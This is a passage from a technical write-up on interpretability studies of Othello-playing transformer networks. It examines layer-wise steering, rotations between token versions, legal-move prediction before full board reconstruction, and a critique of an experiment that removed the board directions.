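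Steering the Classic and DelFlank network works at layers 2 and 3 but has essentially no effect at layer 5. The early edits also improve the DelFlank board. On move lists legal in both games, a layer-5 probe reads 67.1% of DelFlank squares correctly without steering, 77.4% after steering at layer 2 and 75.8% after steering at layer 3. If an edit changes which rules the network applies, later layers can build a different board from the same moves, rather than simply undoing the edit. By layer 5 the network has mostly built the Classic board, and changing the game signal no longer helps.

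A third network learned Classic Othello in two versions, with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation that turns activations from the first version into those from the second, using pairs of matching games and all layers together. They then gave the network a game in the first version, rotated its activations at one layer and tested whether it predicted the right moves in the second. Their score compares the predicted probabilities $Q$ with the ideal ones $P$ and a uniform guess $U$:

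$$\alpha_{\text{score}} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The score based on it is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a uniform guess. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 because the network confidently predicted moves in the wrong version. Rotating at any of layers 1 to 7 brought the score close to 1, but rotating at layer 8 did not, as described earlier.

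The rotation's success at layer 7 is consistent with the failure of late board edits in Hazineh and colleagues' network. A rotation converts the whole vector, including any move predictions already in it, whereas a board edit leaves those predictions unchanged. The rotation therefore tests whether the two versions share a format at each layer, but it doesn't test whether later layers still use the board.

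### Correct moves before a correct board

As described earlier, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, a correct list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. This suggests that Othello-GPT does not always work out the whole board before the legal moves.

Requiring all 64 squares to be right is a strict test. A probe with 99% accuracy on each square and independent errors would get only about 53% of boards entirely right. But the pattern also held under the looser tests, so the strictness can't fully explain it.

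The network may need little of the board state late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. If all ten remaining empty squares are legal, ranking empty squares above filled ones gives a perfect answer, and the first attention layer already makes it readable which squares are empty. If only eight of the ten are legal, a random ranking of the empty squares has a 1 in 45 chance of putting the eight legal ones first, so the network needs another rule. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may combine emptiness with simpler features, such as whether a square is on the border or has the player's own discs around it.

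However, the board state still affects moves late in the game. In positions after move 30, their edits reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112, which is proportionally almost as large a reduction as over the whole test set. They propose that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and corrects it later using the board state.

Hazineh and colleagues found that single-layer edits lose their effect late in the game, and suggest that the network may then rely on surface statistics. Edits at every layer could still work at that stage if the network uses both the board state and surface statistics, because editing every layer may be strong enough to override the surface statistics when editing one layer is not. Successful edits show that the board representation can change late moves, but not that the network would make more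 mistakes without it.

### Removing the board directions

Deleting the board state from the activations could show whether the network needs it. Singh and colleagues did part of this in the test described earlier. They removed the board directions after block 6, and a newly trained probe then scored only 33%, which they take as confirmation that the representation is unique.

If the result holds, it strengthens the evidence from edits, because an edit along the probe directions would change the only linear copy of the board. An untouched second linear copy could then not explain a failed edit.

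But 33% is the chance level only if the three contents are equally common or the score weights them equally. It is well below the baselines of 47% and 61.8% given earlier for ordinary positions, and Singh and colleagues don't mention balancing the classes. If 33% is ordinary accuracy, the new probe did worse than one that doesn't use the activations, so something must have gone wrong, perhaps in its training.

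Even with equal weights, 33% is suspiciously low. Most squares are empty early in the game and full late, so a probe that can still read the move number should beat a constant guess. The probe might also use neighbouring squares, since their contents are related and removing the directions for one square need not remove everything about its neighbours.

Removing a probe's directions does not usually remove all the readable signal either. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the signal was $(3,0)$ and the noise had standard deviation 1.2 and correlation 0.8. The best probe used the weights $(1,-0.8)$ and was right 99.998% of the time. Removing that direction leaves only the direction $(0.8,1)$, along which the signal has size 1.87 and the noise has standard deviation 1.60. A new probe would therefore be right with probability

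$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.87}{1.60}\right)\approx88\%$$

although the vector never held a second copy of the signal. The first probe used the second coordinate to cancel noise, so its direction was not the same as the direction of the signal.

A clearer test would report accuracy for each class and the score of a constant guess on the same positions, and would check that the new probe had trained properly. It could also run blocks 7 and 8 on the activations with the board directions removed and count the illegal moves. If the network still played legally, those blocks would not need the board directions at that point. Repeating the test after every block, and removing the same number of random directions as a control, would measure how much the network depends on the board directions at each depth.
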